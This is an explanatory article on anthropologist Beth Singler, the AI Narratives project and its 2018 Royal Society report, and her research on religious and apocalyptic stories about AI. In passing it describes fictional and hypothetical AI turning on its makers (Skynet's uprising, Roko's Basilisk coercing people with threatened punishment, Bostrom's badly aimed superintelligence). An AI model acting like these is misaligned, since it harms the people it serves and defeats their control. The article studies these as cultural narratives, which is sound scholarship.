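# Beth Singler, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the AI Narratives project

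## What was the AI Narratives project, and what did it conclude?

Beth Singler is an anthropologist who studies how people respond to artificial intelligence (AI), particularly the role of religious ideas in those responses. She has been Assistant Professor in Digital Religion(s) at the University of Zurich since October 2022, according to her CV (Singler, 2026). Before that she worked at the University of Cambridge, where she was also an associate fellow of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence from 2016, according to her University of Zurich biography. An associate fellow is affiliated with the centre but employed elsewhere.

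The Leverhulme Centre studies the near-term and long-term opportunities and dangers of AI. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, where part of the proposal took shape, announced the Leverhulme Centre in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015). The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, gave £10 million to get computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists working together on the questions that AI raises for humanity. Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley joined as partners, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015).

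The AI Narratives project was a joint undertaking of the Centre and the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. It studied the stories people tell about intelligent machines and how those stories affect the technology. Its main product is a short Royal Society report, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which uses a broad definition of narrative from the literary theorist Mieke Bal: an "ensemble of texts, images, spectacles, events and cultural artefacts that 'tell a story'". AI narratives are therefore stories and portrayals of intelligent machines, fictional or factual, including films, newspaper articles and scientists' public lectures. The machine can be a robot, a cyborg or a clockwork automaton, as long as somebody has ascribed intelligence to it.

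The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence uses a related word, *imaginary*, in describing its work on AI and racial injustice. An imaginary is a widely shared picture of the future that guides what people expect, fear and build. For example, the widespread expectation that clever machines will one day turn on their makers is an imaginary, and many narratives, including *The Terminator*, contribute to it.

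### Origins, workshops and team

The AI Narratives team traced the project to questions that came up in a Royal Society public dialogue, and in parallel work with the British Academy on the governance of data. The dialogue, held in 2016 and 2017, was the first in the UK on machine learning, the branch of AI in which computers learn from examples. AI researchers met demographically representative groups of the public to discuss uses in health care, marketing and policing. *Machine learning* (Craig, 2017), a talk by the Society's chief science policy officer, Claire Craig, lists questions people ask that are at least as much about power as about engineering: who benefits, who carries the risks, who pays, and whether it is fair.

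The team began with three worries: popular stories seemed to have drifted away from the state of the science, frightening stories seemed to dominate, and too narrow a group of people was telling the stories. Its conclusions were close to these worries, so the workshops are best seen as gathering and sharpening a view more than testing one.

The project held four workshops in Cambridge and London, attended by more than 150 experts in all. At the first, on 16 May 2017, a group of mostly scholars discussed which stories about intelligent machines are most common and where they come from. On 30 May, scientists who had lived through public disputes over nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change described how those disputes had gone. The third workshop, on 13 and 14 July 2017, was part of the Centre's annual conference. It covered how stories shape the technology itself, and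 the participants included AI researchers such as Stuart Russell and Murray Shanahan. The fourth, on 3 May 2018, brought in people who tell the stories for a living, including staff of the BBC and *The Economist* and the graphic artist Sydney Padua.

The team had seven members. Stephen Cave was the Centre's executive director, and Kanta Dihal was its postdoctoral researcher and the project's coordinator. Sarah Dillon, a literary scholar, directed the Centre's wider programme on narratives and justice. Craig, Jessica Montgomery and Lindsay Taylor worked for the Royal Society. Singler was a research fellow at Homerton College, Cambridge, by the time of publication. Cave and Dihal wrote the project's framework of hopes and fears, but the Leverhulme Centre gives Craig the title of project leader, and *From Homer to HAL*, a University of Cambridge feature on the research, introduces Dillon as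 one of the project leads.

The report's publication date varies between sources. Its imprint is dated November 2018, and the Royal Society's launch notice, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), followed on 11 December. The Cambridge feature gives the publication date as 11 December 2019, almost certainly an error for 2018.

### Bodies, extremes and a narrow cast

The 2018 report's argument starts with the stories about intelligent machines that prevail in the English-speaking West. The team first noticed how often these stories give the machine a human body. One reason is that people tend to treat the human being as the model of intelligence, so they imagine other intelligent beings, including gods and angels, in human shape. Machines in stories also tend to do human jobs, as C-3PO does in *Star Wars* when he works as a translator and diplomat. Film and television also need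 actors, and viewers easily sympathise with the robots in the series *Westworld* because human beings play them.

Fictional AIs with human bodies are usually given a sex, often in exaggerated form. The team's examples were the muscular, murderous T-800 of the *Terminator* films and the beautiful Ava of *Ex Machina*. Some stories feature AIs without human bodies, though these appeal to fewer people than the Terminator does. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", people worship a distributed system until it breaks down, and in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, benevolent disembodied Minds govern society.

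Prevalent stories about AI also tend to be extreme, and not only in fiction. In 2014 Russell, Stephen Hawking and two other eminent scientists wrote in a newspaper that AI might help humanity eradicate war, disease and poverty. Cave and Dihal sorted the extremes into four hopes, each paired with a fear. They presented this scheme at the workshops and set it out in full in a 2019 article. The examples here follow the summary in *Scary Robots*, a paper by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal that reports a survey of the British public on the eight hopes and fears.

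| Hope | Example | Paired fear | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | AI discovers treatments that let people live forever | Inhumanity | People enhance their bodies until they are more machine than human |
| Ease | Computers take over everyday tasks | Obsolescence | The same computers put people out of work |
| Gratification | AI becomes the perfect friend, always ready to listen | Alienation | People come to prefer AI to each other |
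| Dominance | AI supplies an army with smarter weapons | Uprising | The AI turns on the people it was meant to protect |

In this account, each hope produces its own fear, because a machine that can fulfil the hope must have abilities that also make the bad outcome possible. Skynet, in the *Terminator* films, is an example of the fourth pair. Its builders wanted a defence network for the power it would give them, but it becomes self-aware. In *The automaton chronicles*, a short history of such stories, Cave and Dihal (2018) traced the problem to a wish for servants "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status".

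If that is right, control is what turns a story from hope to fear, and the team had some quantitative support for this. Gabriel Recchia, a Cambridge researcher, analysed more than 100,000 film subtitles for the first workshop and found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring motif in films about AI. Members of the public had raised the same concern in the machine learning dialogue.

The team's remaining complaint was about who tells the stories and who appears in them. Workshop participants spoke of "narrative injustice", meaning that some groups seldom get to write the influential stories or appear in them as protagonists, and suffer from the stereotypes the stories repeat. Stock pictures of robots, for instance, mostly show a white plastic man with Caucasian features. In *Ex Machina*, the man who judges whether a female robot has humanlike intelligence has no expertise, and the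 person who chose him expected him to find her attractive.

Some of the reasons for this narrowness have nothing to do with AI. Women and people of colour have less access to training, money and platforms. Studios approve films that resemble earlier successes, and as the director Lana Wachowski complained, "the system abhors originality". News editors under time pressure use familiar images. Storytelling also favours conflict, because a perfect world makes for a dull plot. Money and goodwill cannot remove this last constraint, which is a problem for anyone hoping for calmer stories about AI.

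### From stories to consequences

The team reasoned that most people know little about how AI works, so they form their expectations from the applications they have used and the stories around them. If those stories exaggerate what AI will do, developers and journalists may do the same, feeding a bubble of hype. When it bursts, the public loses confidence in the technology and its advocates. Meanwhile, research money may have gone to whatever was prominent in the stories, at the expense of other fields.

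Misplaced fear of killer robots leaves less room in public debate for biased decisions by algorithms, loss of privacy and fragile digital infrastructure, which were already problems in 2018 but are harder to turn into a gripping story. Fear may also lead people to refuse applications that would have helped them. Policymakers respond to the stories that move their voters, and they absorb the same stories themselves. Frightening stories may lead them to regulate too heavily or spend their time on dangers that never arrive, while inflated hopes can persuade them to leave an industry alone when it needs attention.

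Whether a fear counts as "false" depends on an estimate of what the technology will do. The team thought that much of what the stories focus on was "decades if not centuries" away, and that humanlike AI might be impossible. That view was fairly common in 2018 but quickly became dated, and it is now harder for anyone to say confidently which fears are reasonable and which are distracting.

The team had less evidence for its causal claim than for its description of the stories. It stated outright that narratives have effects in the real world, but qualified most of the particular consequences with "may" or "can". Four outside reviewers read the report, which is a write-up of workshop discussions, and the team made clear that it was not a systematic review of the research. The team wanted others to carry out further studies, including a large survey of whether science fiction influences AI researchers'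 careers and choice of problems, and work tracking media coverage against public opinion and policy. Establishing the causal chain would require results of this kind, some of which later studies have supplied. Dillon stated the project's ambition in the University of Cambridge feature: "What we want to do is convince everyone how powerful AI narratives are."

### Nuclear power, GM crops and climate change

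The team offered analogies instead of direct evidence about AI, drawing on the second workshop and the experience of people who had been closely involved in earlier debates.

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, promised that nuclear power would make electricity "too cheap to meter". It did not, and critics were still quoting him decades later. Midway through the project, the Royal Society had explained that early optimism sets unintended milestones, and people then judge the technology by whether it meets them. The other nuclear story was the mushroom cloud. Some workshop participants thought the fear it caused had helped, by pushing people in the industry to build safety into their working culture from an early stage. The team concluded that extreme fear can have good results and that the same might hold for AI, which complicates its own case against frightening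 stories.

Nuclear power is an imperfect guide, though. It came after the bombing of Hiroshima and had accidents at Windscale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, as the team acknowledged. It is hard to tell how much of the public's caution came from stories and how much from these events.

Stories about GM crops concerned ownership as much as safety. Supporters promised food for the hungry, such as rice with added vitamin A. Opponents asked who was developing the crops and who would profit, and GM became a "lightning rod" for wider anger about corporate power and the legacy of colonialism. The team saw a close parallel in AI, where a few large companies also dominate and promise great social benefits. It concluded that such concerns can draw debate away from a technology's actual risks and benefits. But who controls a technology is arguably one of its risks, and the team partly conceded this by adding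 that people judge a technology by who gains from it and who is exposed to harm. Better science communication will not settle a dispute over who controls a technology and who benefits from it.

The team drew a lesson about uncertainty from climate change. Words such as "unlikely" and "low confidence" mean different things to climate scientists and to other people, and a harm decades away can leave people feeling powerless or uninterested. Public trust in the scientists matters too. The team concluded that clear models help, if they show what is uncertain and how different choices would lead to different futures.

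### What the team recommended

The team proposed adding to the existing stories and improving the conditions under which people tell them. It rejected the most obvious remedy, trying to control public narratives, as "neither achievable nor desirable".

The project advised scientists and journalists to say how confident they are and to find ways of exciting an audience without feeding hype. They could also look for images other than the humanoid robot. Workshop participants suggested the collective intelligence of ants and bees, or of a business. They also suggested everyday uses of AI, arguing that good art has often come from mundane material. A researcher can also start from the familiar picture of the Terminator, explain why it is implausible, and then describe what current systems do.

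The team pointed to existing networks such as Women in Machine Learning and Black in AI as ways to widen the range of voices. It also wanted more public dialogue like that which had started the project, training for researchers who take part, and funding for public engagement within large AI research grants. It praised examples including the Royal Society's own lecture series on AI and a set of citizens' juries on automated decisions. A footnote discloses that the AI company DeepMind supported both, which is a little uncomfortable given the lessons of the GM case about corporate influence and trust. The team's list for research began with looking beyond the English-speaking West, and the Centre had already started a Global AI Narratives project to do so.

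There is some tension between declining to control the stories and wanting them to be different. The report mostly handles this by making well-founded debate the goal, whatever the public then decides. The Royal Society's launch notice is less careful, opening with a call for more diverse portrayals of AI "to secure public confidence in the potential of the technology". This assumes that a better-informed public would be more confident.

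## What did Beth Singler do at the Leverhulme Centre?

Singler was an associate fellow of the Leverhulme Centre and always had another employer. During the AI Narratives workshops she worked for the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion, at St Edmund's College, Cambridge. She had joined in February 2016 to work as a researcher on a project called "Human Identity in the Age of Nearly Human Machines". According to her CV, she did fieldwork among AI technologists, surveyed technical and popular sources on AI, and made short documentaries. In October 2018, a month before the date on the AI Narratives report, she moved to Homerton College, Cambridge, where she was Junior Research Fellow in Artificial Intelligence until September 2022.

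Singler also had a different funder from Cave, Dihal and Dillon. A Leverhulme Trust grant to the Centre funded the three of them, according to the funding statement in the Royal Society report. Singler, an anthropologist of religion, was funded during the project by a grant to the Faraday Institute from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which supports research on science, religion and human flourishing. The separate funding may explain some of the division of labour, since the three researchers on the Leverhulme grant also edited the project's book.

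Her CV dates the fellowship from January 2017, but her University of Zurich profile and her page on the Religious Studies Project, a podcast site about the study of religion, give 2016. Either way, she was a fellow before the first workshop.

She probably remained a fellow after moving to Zurich. Her University of Zurich profile, which includes posts she took up in 2025, gives no end date for the fellowship, although it says her Homerton posts and Cambridge teaching ended in 2022. But the affiliation may now be mostly nominal. The Leverhulme Centre still describes her as a researcher at Homerton, and none of the Centre projects in her early 2023 CV ran beyond June 2019.

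### Her part in the AI Narratives project

Singler presented at the first workshop and gave a talk called "The Narratives of Artificial Intelligence" at the third. Cave and Dillon each presented at three workshops, and Dihal and Craig at two. By this rough measure, which leaves out organising and writing, Singler was as active as most of the team.

On 23 January 2018, Singler spoke about AI and film at a public seminar in Cambridge, where Cave spoke about hopes and fears, Dillon about gender and Dihal about personhood. Singler had worked in the film business as a freelance script editor in London between 2002 and 2010.

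She also spoke about AI narratives to policymakers and AI developers. In March 2017, two months before the project's first workshop, she gave a talk called "The Stories We Tell Ourselves about Artificial Intelligence" at a Foreign Office workshop in Berlin on British and German collaboration. In September 2018 she spoke on AI narratives at Google DeepMind.

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI narratives* page lists Singler among the 2018 report's seven authors. They did not sign individual parts, so the text doesn't show who wrote what. However, the team suggested using well-known stories as "recognisable hooks" for less familiar ideas from researchers, and cited her short films as the example in a footnote.

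### Short films and public advice

The series is called *Rise of the Machines*, which is also the subtitle of the third *Terminator* film. The first documentary, *Pain in the Machine*, is about whether robots should feel pain, and Singler interviewed theologians and philosophers for it. Viewers who come for the Terminator therefore get a question about suffering instead of war. The drawback is that every film or talk that opens with the Terminator also keeps that image in circulation.

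Singler made *Pain in the Machine* with £4,000 from a Cambridge and Wellcome Trust scheme for short films. The film won the Arts and Humanities Research Council's Best Research Film of the Year award in 2017, which came with £2,000 for the next one. She planned four films and completed the last, *Ghost in the Machine*, at Homerton. They were part of her work at the Faraday Institute and Homerton, and the AI Narratives project drew on them but did not commission them.

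According to her CV, Singler gave evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in November 2017, and the committee cited her research and films in its final report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, published in April 2018. The AI Narratives team later cited the report when arguing that people form their expectations of AI partly from prevalent stories. If the committee relied on Singler for this point, its report would not be independent support for the team's view.

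There is a similar overlap with the citizens' juries on automated decisions, which the team praised as a model of public dialogue. The RSA, a British charity that works on social questions, ran the juries. Its *Forum for Ethical AI* page lists Singler on the advisory board, and she says she was co-chair throughout 2018, advising on how to set up and run the juries. The 2018 report discloses DeepMind's support for the juries but identifies Singler only by her Homerton post. Readers would have benefited from knowing about the connection, though it is not improper to recommend a project one has advised.

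### Global AI Narratives and Faith and AI

Global AI Narratives, the follow-on project on stories from outside the English-speaking West, began in 2018. The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded it, reasoning that AI will affect everyone even though Americans and Europeans dominate the discussion. The foundation also assumed that public perceptions will "largely determine" how different regions develop, use and regulate the technology. The 2018 report made weaker claims about most of the specific effects of stories.

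*Global AI Narratives* describes a plan to hold one- or two-day workshops in different regions, where local scholars, artists and AI researchers would present their own culture's stories. The Centre would then share the findings among the regions. A workshop took place in Tokyo on 12 September 2018, with Toshie Takahashi of Waseda University as the Japanese partner.

Japanese stories also tend to give AI a body, but the machine is more often a friend or a tool than a servant. The AI Narratives team noted that the usual picture of an intelligent machine in Britain is the Terminator, whereas in Japan it is Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat. The contrast suggests that at least some of the fear of a machine uprising comes from local culture rather than being a natural response to intelligent machines, though two famous characters are weak evidence about two whole cultures.

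According to her CV, Singler was co-investigator from September 2018 to June 2019 and co-wrote the successful grant application. The CV lists £300,000 in funding from the Templeton foundation and Google DeepMind. It is the only source for her title and that figure, but the Leverhulme Centre confirms that she was collaborating on the project. The work continued long after June 2019, with twenty workshops by 2021, so she seems to have done more to start the project than to carry it through.

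Singler was a full member of the team and an author of its report, but she did not lead either project. The list of partners in *Global AI Narratives* covers the people in charge at both British institutions. It gives Cave, Dillon and Craig as project leads and Dihal as coordinator, and does not include Singler. The University of Cambridge's *AI narratives* page, which describes the impact of the research, also leaves her out, but this is weaker evidence because the page names only Dillon and Dihal and so omits two of the project leads.

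She had a larger role in Faith and AI, a smaller project that she co-founded in May 2017, according to her CV. The Centre's reasoning was that discussions of AI often leave out religious communities, although religion is central to many people's thinking about right and wrong, and religious traditions have centuries of ethical thought to offer. The project's aims were to listen to these communities as well as inform them, and to bring in faiths beyond Judaism, Christianity and Islam.

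Singler describes a series of workshops with faith leaders at St George's House, Windsor Castle, on AI ethics and social issues. The first took place in 2018, with contributors from many faiths, and she was a speaker and leader at one in March 2019. Her involvement ended in June 2019, according to her CV.

Faith and AI made up for an omission in the 2018 report. When the team discussed whose voices were missing from stories about AI, it concentrated on gender and race and said little about religious believers. A debate about killer robots and lost jobs offers little help to a Muslim or Buddhist who wants to know whether a machine should give spiritual advice. Faith and AI was also the part of the Centre's work that drew most directly on Singler's training in the study of religion.

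### The machine as a child

The AI Narratives workshops also led to a book, *AI Narratives* (2020), edited by Cave, Dihal and Dillon. Singler wrote the eleventh of its sixteen chapters, *Artificial Intelligence and the Parent–Child Narrative*, which is her main individual contribution to the project. The chapter is about stories that treat an intelligent machine as a child and its maker as a parent. She argues that such stories carry a culture's assumptions about human children over to machines.

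She starts with the biological analogies people use to think about AI. Engineers talk about neural networks and machines that learn, and the mathematician Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that building a machine with a child's mind and educating it might be easier than building an adult one. Once people think of a machine as something like a living creature, they can easily think of it as having parents.

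This habit is usually called anthropomorphism, the treatment of nonhuman things as human. Singler wants a more precise account, so she draws on cognitive anthropology, which studies how people in different cultures think and categorize the world. She asks which human attributes people project onto the machine. Writers make a robot more human by giving it either innocence or ambition, for example, but the two portrayals are quite different.

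These attributes come with cultural assumptions. People disagree about what a child is, when childhood ends, and what parents and children owe each other. Some think children are naturally good, while others think they are wild until somebody civilises them. A story about an AI child has to draw on some such view, and the audience may unknowingly accept it as a fact about the technology.

Singler uses ethnographic research on the concept of the child to bring out these assumptions. She had done such research for her doctoral thesis on the Indigo Children, a New Age idea that certain people, first identified as children, belong to a new and spiritually advanced generation. The adults who believed this revised the definition of a child, using the language of science and evolution as well as spirituality. Films about robot children present her with a similar problem, with a machine in place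 of the special child.

Her examples include *Star Trek: Insurrection* (1998), in which a boy teaches the android Data to play because Data wants to know what it is like to be a child. Another is *Tron: Legacy* (2010), in which a programmer has a human son and has also created a program in his own image, which turned against him. The film is partly about which of these two offspring is his true heir.

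Both Data and the program have a male maker and no mother. Davidson draws attention to this part of the chapter in *Humanizing Machines and Dehumanizing Humans*. Human reproduction needs a woman and a man, but the creators of AI "children" are nearly always men. Singler sees this as "supporting a larger cultural narrative of who can do science and technology". The family story therefore leaves out women as both mothers and engineers, and presents the man's solitary creation as a kind of birth.

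The word "nearly" is needed because there are exceptions. The AI Narratives team itself had pointed to *Conceiving Ada*, a 1997 film in which the AI researcher is a woman. A few well-chosen films can show how the pattern works, but establishing how common it is would require a count across many films. In the same book, Recchia made that kind of count for the word "control". The pattern fits the 2018 report's wider complaint about who appears in stories about AI. Singler had already written about creation and parenthood in *Blade Runner 2049* for a collection published in 2019.

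Family comparisons can hide other things besides women. In her review of the book, Henrickson (2020) connects Singler's chapter with how people use familiar, or familial, circumstances to make sense of systems they cannot fully understand. Such comparisons may be comforting but misleading. A film can give a machine one father, but a real AI system usually comes from a company, many engineers and a lot of data that other people produced. People also forgive a child's mistakes because the child is still learning. If they are as patient with a commercial product, they may forget to ask who is responsible when it does harm.

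Henrickson's main criticism of the book is that its authors always measure machines against humans and seldom imagine machine intelligence as something separate. That is fair for a book about imaginative thinking, but it applies less to Singler, whose chapter is about why people make that comparison. She is more concerned with what the stories show about the people telling them than with what an AI would be like.

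### The machine as a slave

Singler had written about another relationship between maker and machine in *AI slaves*, a 2018 article for general readers in The Conversation. She argued that the story of master and slave dominated accounts of AI. Its history runs from the golden handmaids of Greek myth to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, whose robots take their name from a Czech word for forced labour. She quoted a 1950s advertisement promising that by 1965 everyone would again have personal slaves, this time robots.

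She argued that the expectation of service is so strong that people see automation where there is none. Her example is a pizza customer who apparently mistook a minimum-wage worker for a machine. Companies also sell AI as something that will disrupt capitalism, while the assistants they offer keep the old hierarchy. She mentions Azuma Hikari, a Japanese AI assistant that tells its "master" it has missed him.

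For Singler, the fear of rebellion arises because people want two contradictory things, obedient servants and machines with minds. Most people think a being with a mind will want to be free, so owners have more to worry about as the technology improves. Cave and Dihal made much the same point about servants with superhuman abilities, and Dihal's chapter in the book is about AI and slavery. The group shared this theme, while the parent and child were more distinctively Singler's subject.

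The stories differ most in how human control ends. A slave gets free by escaping or rebelling, but a child normally grows up, and good parents accept that their authority will end. Someone who thinks of AI as a child can imagine a peaceful transfer of power, which is very hard to picture in the slave story. That doesn't make the family story a better guide to the technology, because parents usually share a good deal with their grown children, including human nature, and nothing in the metaphor guarantees this for a machine.

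## How does the project connect with her research on religious and apocalyptic stories?

In stories that portray machines as children or slaves, the machine starts out below its maker, but most of Singler's own research concerns people who place the machine above themselves, as a saviour, a judge or a god. She studies AI apocalypticism, the expectation that AI will end or completely transform the present world, for good or ill. The term covers hopeful expectations too because the biblical apocalypse ends in a perfect new world, as the scholar of religion Robert Geraci pointed out in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*.

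This research and the AI Narratives project ran at the same time and share much of their subject matter. The project mostly surveyed portrayals of AI and examined how to improve them, while Singler usually studies what people do with such stories, including how they argue, joke, give money and plan their lives.

### Roko's Basilisk

The first research from her Faraday Institute project was a conference paper, *Don't read this post* (Singler, 2016), on a thought experiment called Roko's Basilisk. Singler chose the title because the thought experiment supposedly endangers anyone who hears of it.

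Roko's basilisk first appeared in 2010 on LessWrong, an online forum devoted to rational thinking. A member called Roko imagined a future superintelligent AI that could end suffering and let humanity flourish. He argued that such an AI would have a moral reason to punish anyone who had known it might exist and failed to help build it, since fear of the punishment would speed its arrival. It could even punish people who had already died by tormenting simulated copies of them. Learning of the argument would therefore put a person at risk, much as the sight of a basilisk was fatal in myth.

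Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers. He banned the topic, which probably helped make it famous.

Singler's 2018 article on the episode, *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's*, traces how the argument draws on older religious ones, particularly Pascal's wager. Pascal reasoned that a believer loses little if God does not exist, whereas a disbeliever could spend eternity in hell if God does exist. Roko's version replaces God with an AI and faith with work on AI.

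Singler called the story "an example of implicit religion" in a comment to The Last Word on Nothing, a science blog. Implicit religion means commitments and practices that work like religion among people who do not call them religious. LessWrong is a good place to look for it because 84.2% of those who answered the question about religion in the forum's 2016 survey held no religious views. Some members noticed the likeness to religion themselves and said they had already come across the idea of the Basilisk at Sunday school.

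The parallel with Pascal is close, but the Basilisk is poor evidence of what most people on the forum believed about AI. The forum's founder suppressed the idea and hoped it was wrong. In Singler's later summary of the episode, the main evidence that the idea hurt anyone is the founder's own statement.

### Hope and despair

Singler returned to the Basilisk in a 2019 article in the journal *Zygon*, "Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism", where she compared the Basilisk with a two-day transhumanist conference at a British university. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. At the conference, she joined the group discussions. She studied LessWrong through digital ethnography, the anthropological study of communities through what they say and do online, and mostly read without posting.

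The conference was her example of hope. It drew 50 to 60 people on its second day, mostly young white men studying philosophy or the sciences. One speaker, whom she calls E, said there was a strong ethical duty to eliminate suffering and that technology could make people happier from birth. Audience members raised Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, in which a drug keeps the lower classes content. E answered that Huxley's society was stagnant, while really happy people would be more active and want to explore. The discussion moved on to descendants who might leave Earth and no longer look human.

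Singler thought this resembled the Christian promise of new and glorified bodies. She told one discussion group that the society's search for the ultimate ground of goodness sounded like talk about God, and they strongly denied it. People can follow a religious pattern without knowing it. But if agreement confirms her interpretation and denial doesn't count against it, it is hard to see what would. This is a general weakness of the idea of implicit religion.

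Singler's main finding was that hope and despair both come from anxiety. The transhumanists hoped for a new kind of human because they found so much wrong with the present one. Both also lead to action. E told the young academics that writing journal articles was not enough. The Basilisk story led to accusations that somebody had designed it to raise money for AI research. She also discusses effective altruism, a movement that overlaps with LessWrong and tries to find the most effective ways of helping others. Its members can pledge a tenth of their income, which she calls a form of "secular tithing".

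She explains the fear with an idea from the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who described dirt as "matter out of place". Singler suggests that people become anxious about AI when they perceive "mind out of place", meaning a mind where they did not expect one. The Basilisk is an extreme case because it seems to make threats even though it does not exist yet.

The hope and despair Singler describes resemble the utopian and dystopian extremes in the 2018 report, but the explanations differ. For Cave and Dihal, the fear grows out of the hope when people lose control, whereas for Singler the anxiety comes first and the hope is a response to it. An obedient machine that seemed to have a mind should be reassuring if fear is about control, as in Cave and Dihal's account, but still disturbing if it is about minds in unexpected places, as in Singler's. Nobody in the project tested this, and one conference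 and one forum are too little evidence to settle it. Singler's division between hope and despair is also a little too neat, since Roko's AI was supposed to bring about human flourishing.

Singler does not make this comparison herself, and the links she does draw are modest. In the notes to the *Zygon* article, she discloses her Leverhulme Centre fellowship and says that Global AI Narratives, then just beginning, would enrich the discussion with anxieties unfamiliar in the English-speaking West. She also says that any study of anxiety about AI must consider the influence of both fictional and factual accounts, which was the project's starting point too, but she does not cite the 2018 report.

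### Pictures and phrases

In 2020 Singler published two articles about religious ideas in more ordinary places. "The AI Creation Meme" analyses 79 pictures that rework Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam*, with a robotic or digital hand reaching towards a human one. One picture, from the European Commission's page for its expert group on AI, shows the two fingertips almost meeting in front of graphs and statistics. The AI had Adam's position in 53 pictures and God's in 26. All the human hands were white and, except for one woman's, male.

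Many of the pictures came from stock image suppliers, and most of the others illustrated pages about business and technology. Singler takes this as evidence against the idea that religion fades as technology advances, because people with no apparent religious purpose still use a religious image when they want to suggest something momentous.

This article is closer to the project's method than her other studies because it surveys portrayals. Its findings about white male hands also fit the team's complaint about stock pictures of robots. It can't show how common the image is, though, because one of her search terms was "artificial intelligence touching". She thinks designers probably placed the hands for visual effect. She also suggests that the arrangement might influence viewers subconsciously, but she would have needed to study viewers to find out.

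For the other article, *Blessed by the algorithm*, Singler (2020) collected 181 tweets from 2014 to 2019 that contained the title phrase. People used it, for instance, when a video they had made did well or when Spotify recommended music they liked. The best-known example came from a driver for the ride-hailing company Lyft, who told a passenger, "Today has been great. I've been blessed by the algorithm." The passenger, a vice-president at Twitter, posted the remark and added that it gave him an eerie feeling.

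Singler attributes this to people's dependence on systems they cannot see into. A driver's income depends on which jobs the software assigns, and the company does not explain the basis for those assignments. The driver may then start to think of the software as having a will of its own and choosing favourites. The tweets contain familiar ideas about how to win a god's favour, such as through prayer, virtue, money or a deal with the devil.

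Singler sorted the tweets by hand into seven types, and her figures should be read with caution. All 33 tweets that she classed purely as being about gig work were comments on the Lyft story, so they all trace back to one driver and one passenger. Only 26 of the 181 tweets had specifically religious content beyond the phrase itself. Singler acknowledges that the phrase is rare and that many people were joking. She argues that jokes and metaphors can contribute to belief, which may be true, but the tweets do not show this happening.

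"Blessed" may also be simply an idiom. People thank the "thrift gods" for a bargain without believing in them. Singler and Eiviler (2025), in *Insights from Current Research on the Entanglements of AI and Religion*, answer that algorithms, unlike thrift gods, have power over people's lives because they affect decisions about money, health and war. This is a good reason to take the metaphor seriously, though it is better evidence of the importance of algorithms than of what the speakers believe.

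These tweets are relevant to the project's complaint about humanlike robots, although Singler does not make the connection. The AI Narratives team hoped that people would find other images and tell more stories about everyday AI. The people tweeting were already talking about everyday AI that had no body, but they still gave it intentions. Removing the robot's body doesn't necessarily make a story more accurate, and it may also hide the company that designed the software and profits from it.

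### The Terminator

The AI Narratives team treated the Terminator mainly as a misleading picture that scientists have to work around, whereas Singler has made it a subject of research. Her 2022 chapter, "AI Apocalypticism and the Religious Impulse In, and From, the Terminator Franchise", examines religion in the films and religious responses to them. According to her website, she also wrote and presented "I'll be back", a BBC Radio 4 documentary for the first film's fortieth anniversary.

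The *Zygon* article gives a small example of how people use the films. In October 2018, Boston Dynamics released a video of its humanoid robot Atlas leaping over obstacles. Twitter users replied with "remember Skynet???" and joked that the company had changed Skynet's name to Atlas for public relations. They used the film to share a fear quickly while half laughing at it. A campaign to correct the film's picture of AI might miss this, because many of these people presumably knew that Atlas was not the Terminator.

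Some people who fear AI did not get the idea from these films. Singler and Eiviler report that Yudkowsky, whom Singler interviewed for the documentary, said he had no interest in "soft" science fiction of that kind.

### What religious likeness proves

A prediction can resemble a religious one and still be true. Forecasts of nuclear war also feature fire from the sky and a few survivors, but their accuracy depends on missiles and governments. Similarly, whether AI will be very dangerous depends on what the systems can do, what goals they pursue and how well people control them.

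The likeness could still matter indirectly if people believe in an AI catastrophe partly because the story is familiar, since they may then overrate the evidence for it. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay from the effective altruism community, argues that implicit religious narratives led the philosopher Toby Ord to overemphasise AI compared with dangers such as climate change. The essay compares the apocalyptic claims of evangelical Christians, climate scientists and AI researchers. But climate scientists base their warnings on measurements, so the apocalyptic form of a claim does little to show whether it is true. People who dislike religion may also have the opposite bias and ignore a sound warning because it reminds them of a sermon.

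Singler discusses two writers who take powerful AI seriously and answer the comparison differently, though neither was replying to her. Randall Reed, who writes on religion, accepts that people imagine superintelligent AI as all-powerful, all-knowing and present everywhere, like the God of monotheism. But he argues that such an AI might really acquire godlike power, and would then be dangerous whatever stories people told about it. Mitchell Howe, writing in 2002 about a hypothetical AI called the Sysop, rejected the comparison because the Sysop would not want worship, would take orders from mortals and could not claim credit for creating the universe.

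Singler also mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that high intelligence does not guarantee good aims, so a superintelligent AI could do enormous damage in pursuit of a badly chosen goal. This argument has no obvious religious premise. Anyone who wants to refute it has to address its reasoning rather than compare it to the Book of Revelation.

Singler objects that Reed overlooks how far apocalyptic scenarios, and even debates about giving AI human values, are products of cultures that already think in apocalyptic terms. This claim about the scenarios' origins is a reason to check the arguments carefully, but Reed could accept it and still be right about the danger. Singler does not claim in these writings that predictions about AI are false because they resemble religion. In the *Zygon* article, she says that judging apocalyptic claims only by whether they come true would miss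 their moral and social commentary.

Scholars of religion often study a belief without ruling on whether it is true, an approach they call methodological agnosticism. In an interview with Liljenberg (2026) for Farsight's *Deus in Machina*, Singler described her position as "always methodologically agnostic". She was talking about AI gods, though, and forecasts are different because evidence can count for or against them. An anthropologist can reasonably leave that evidence to others, but then readers can't learn from her work how worried to be.

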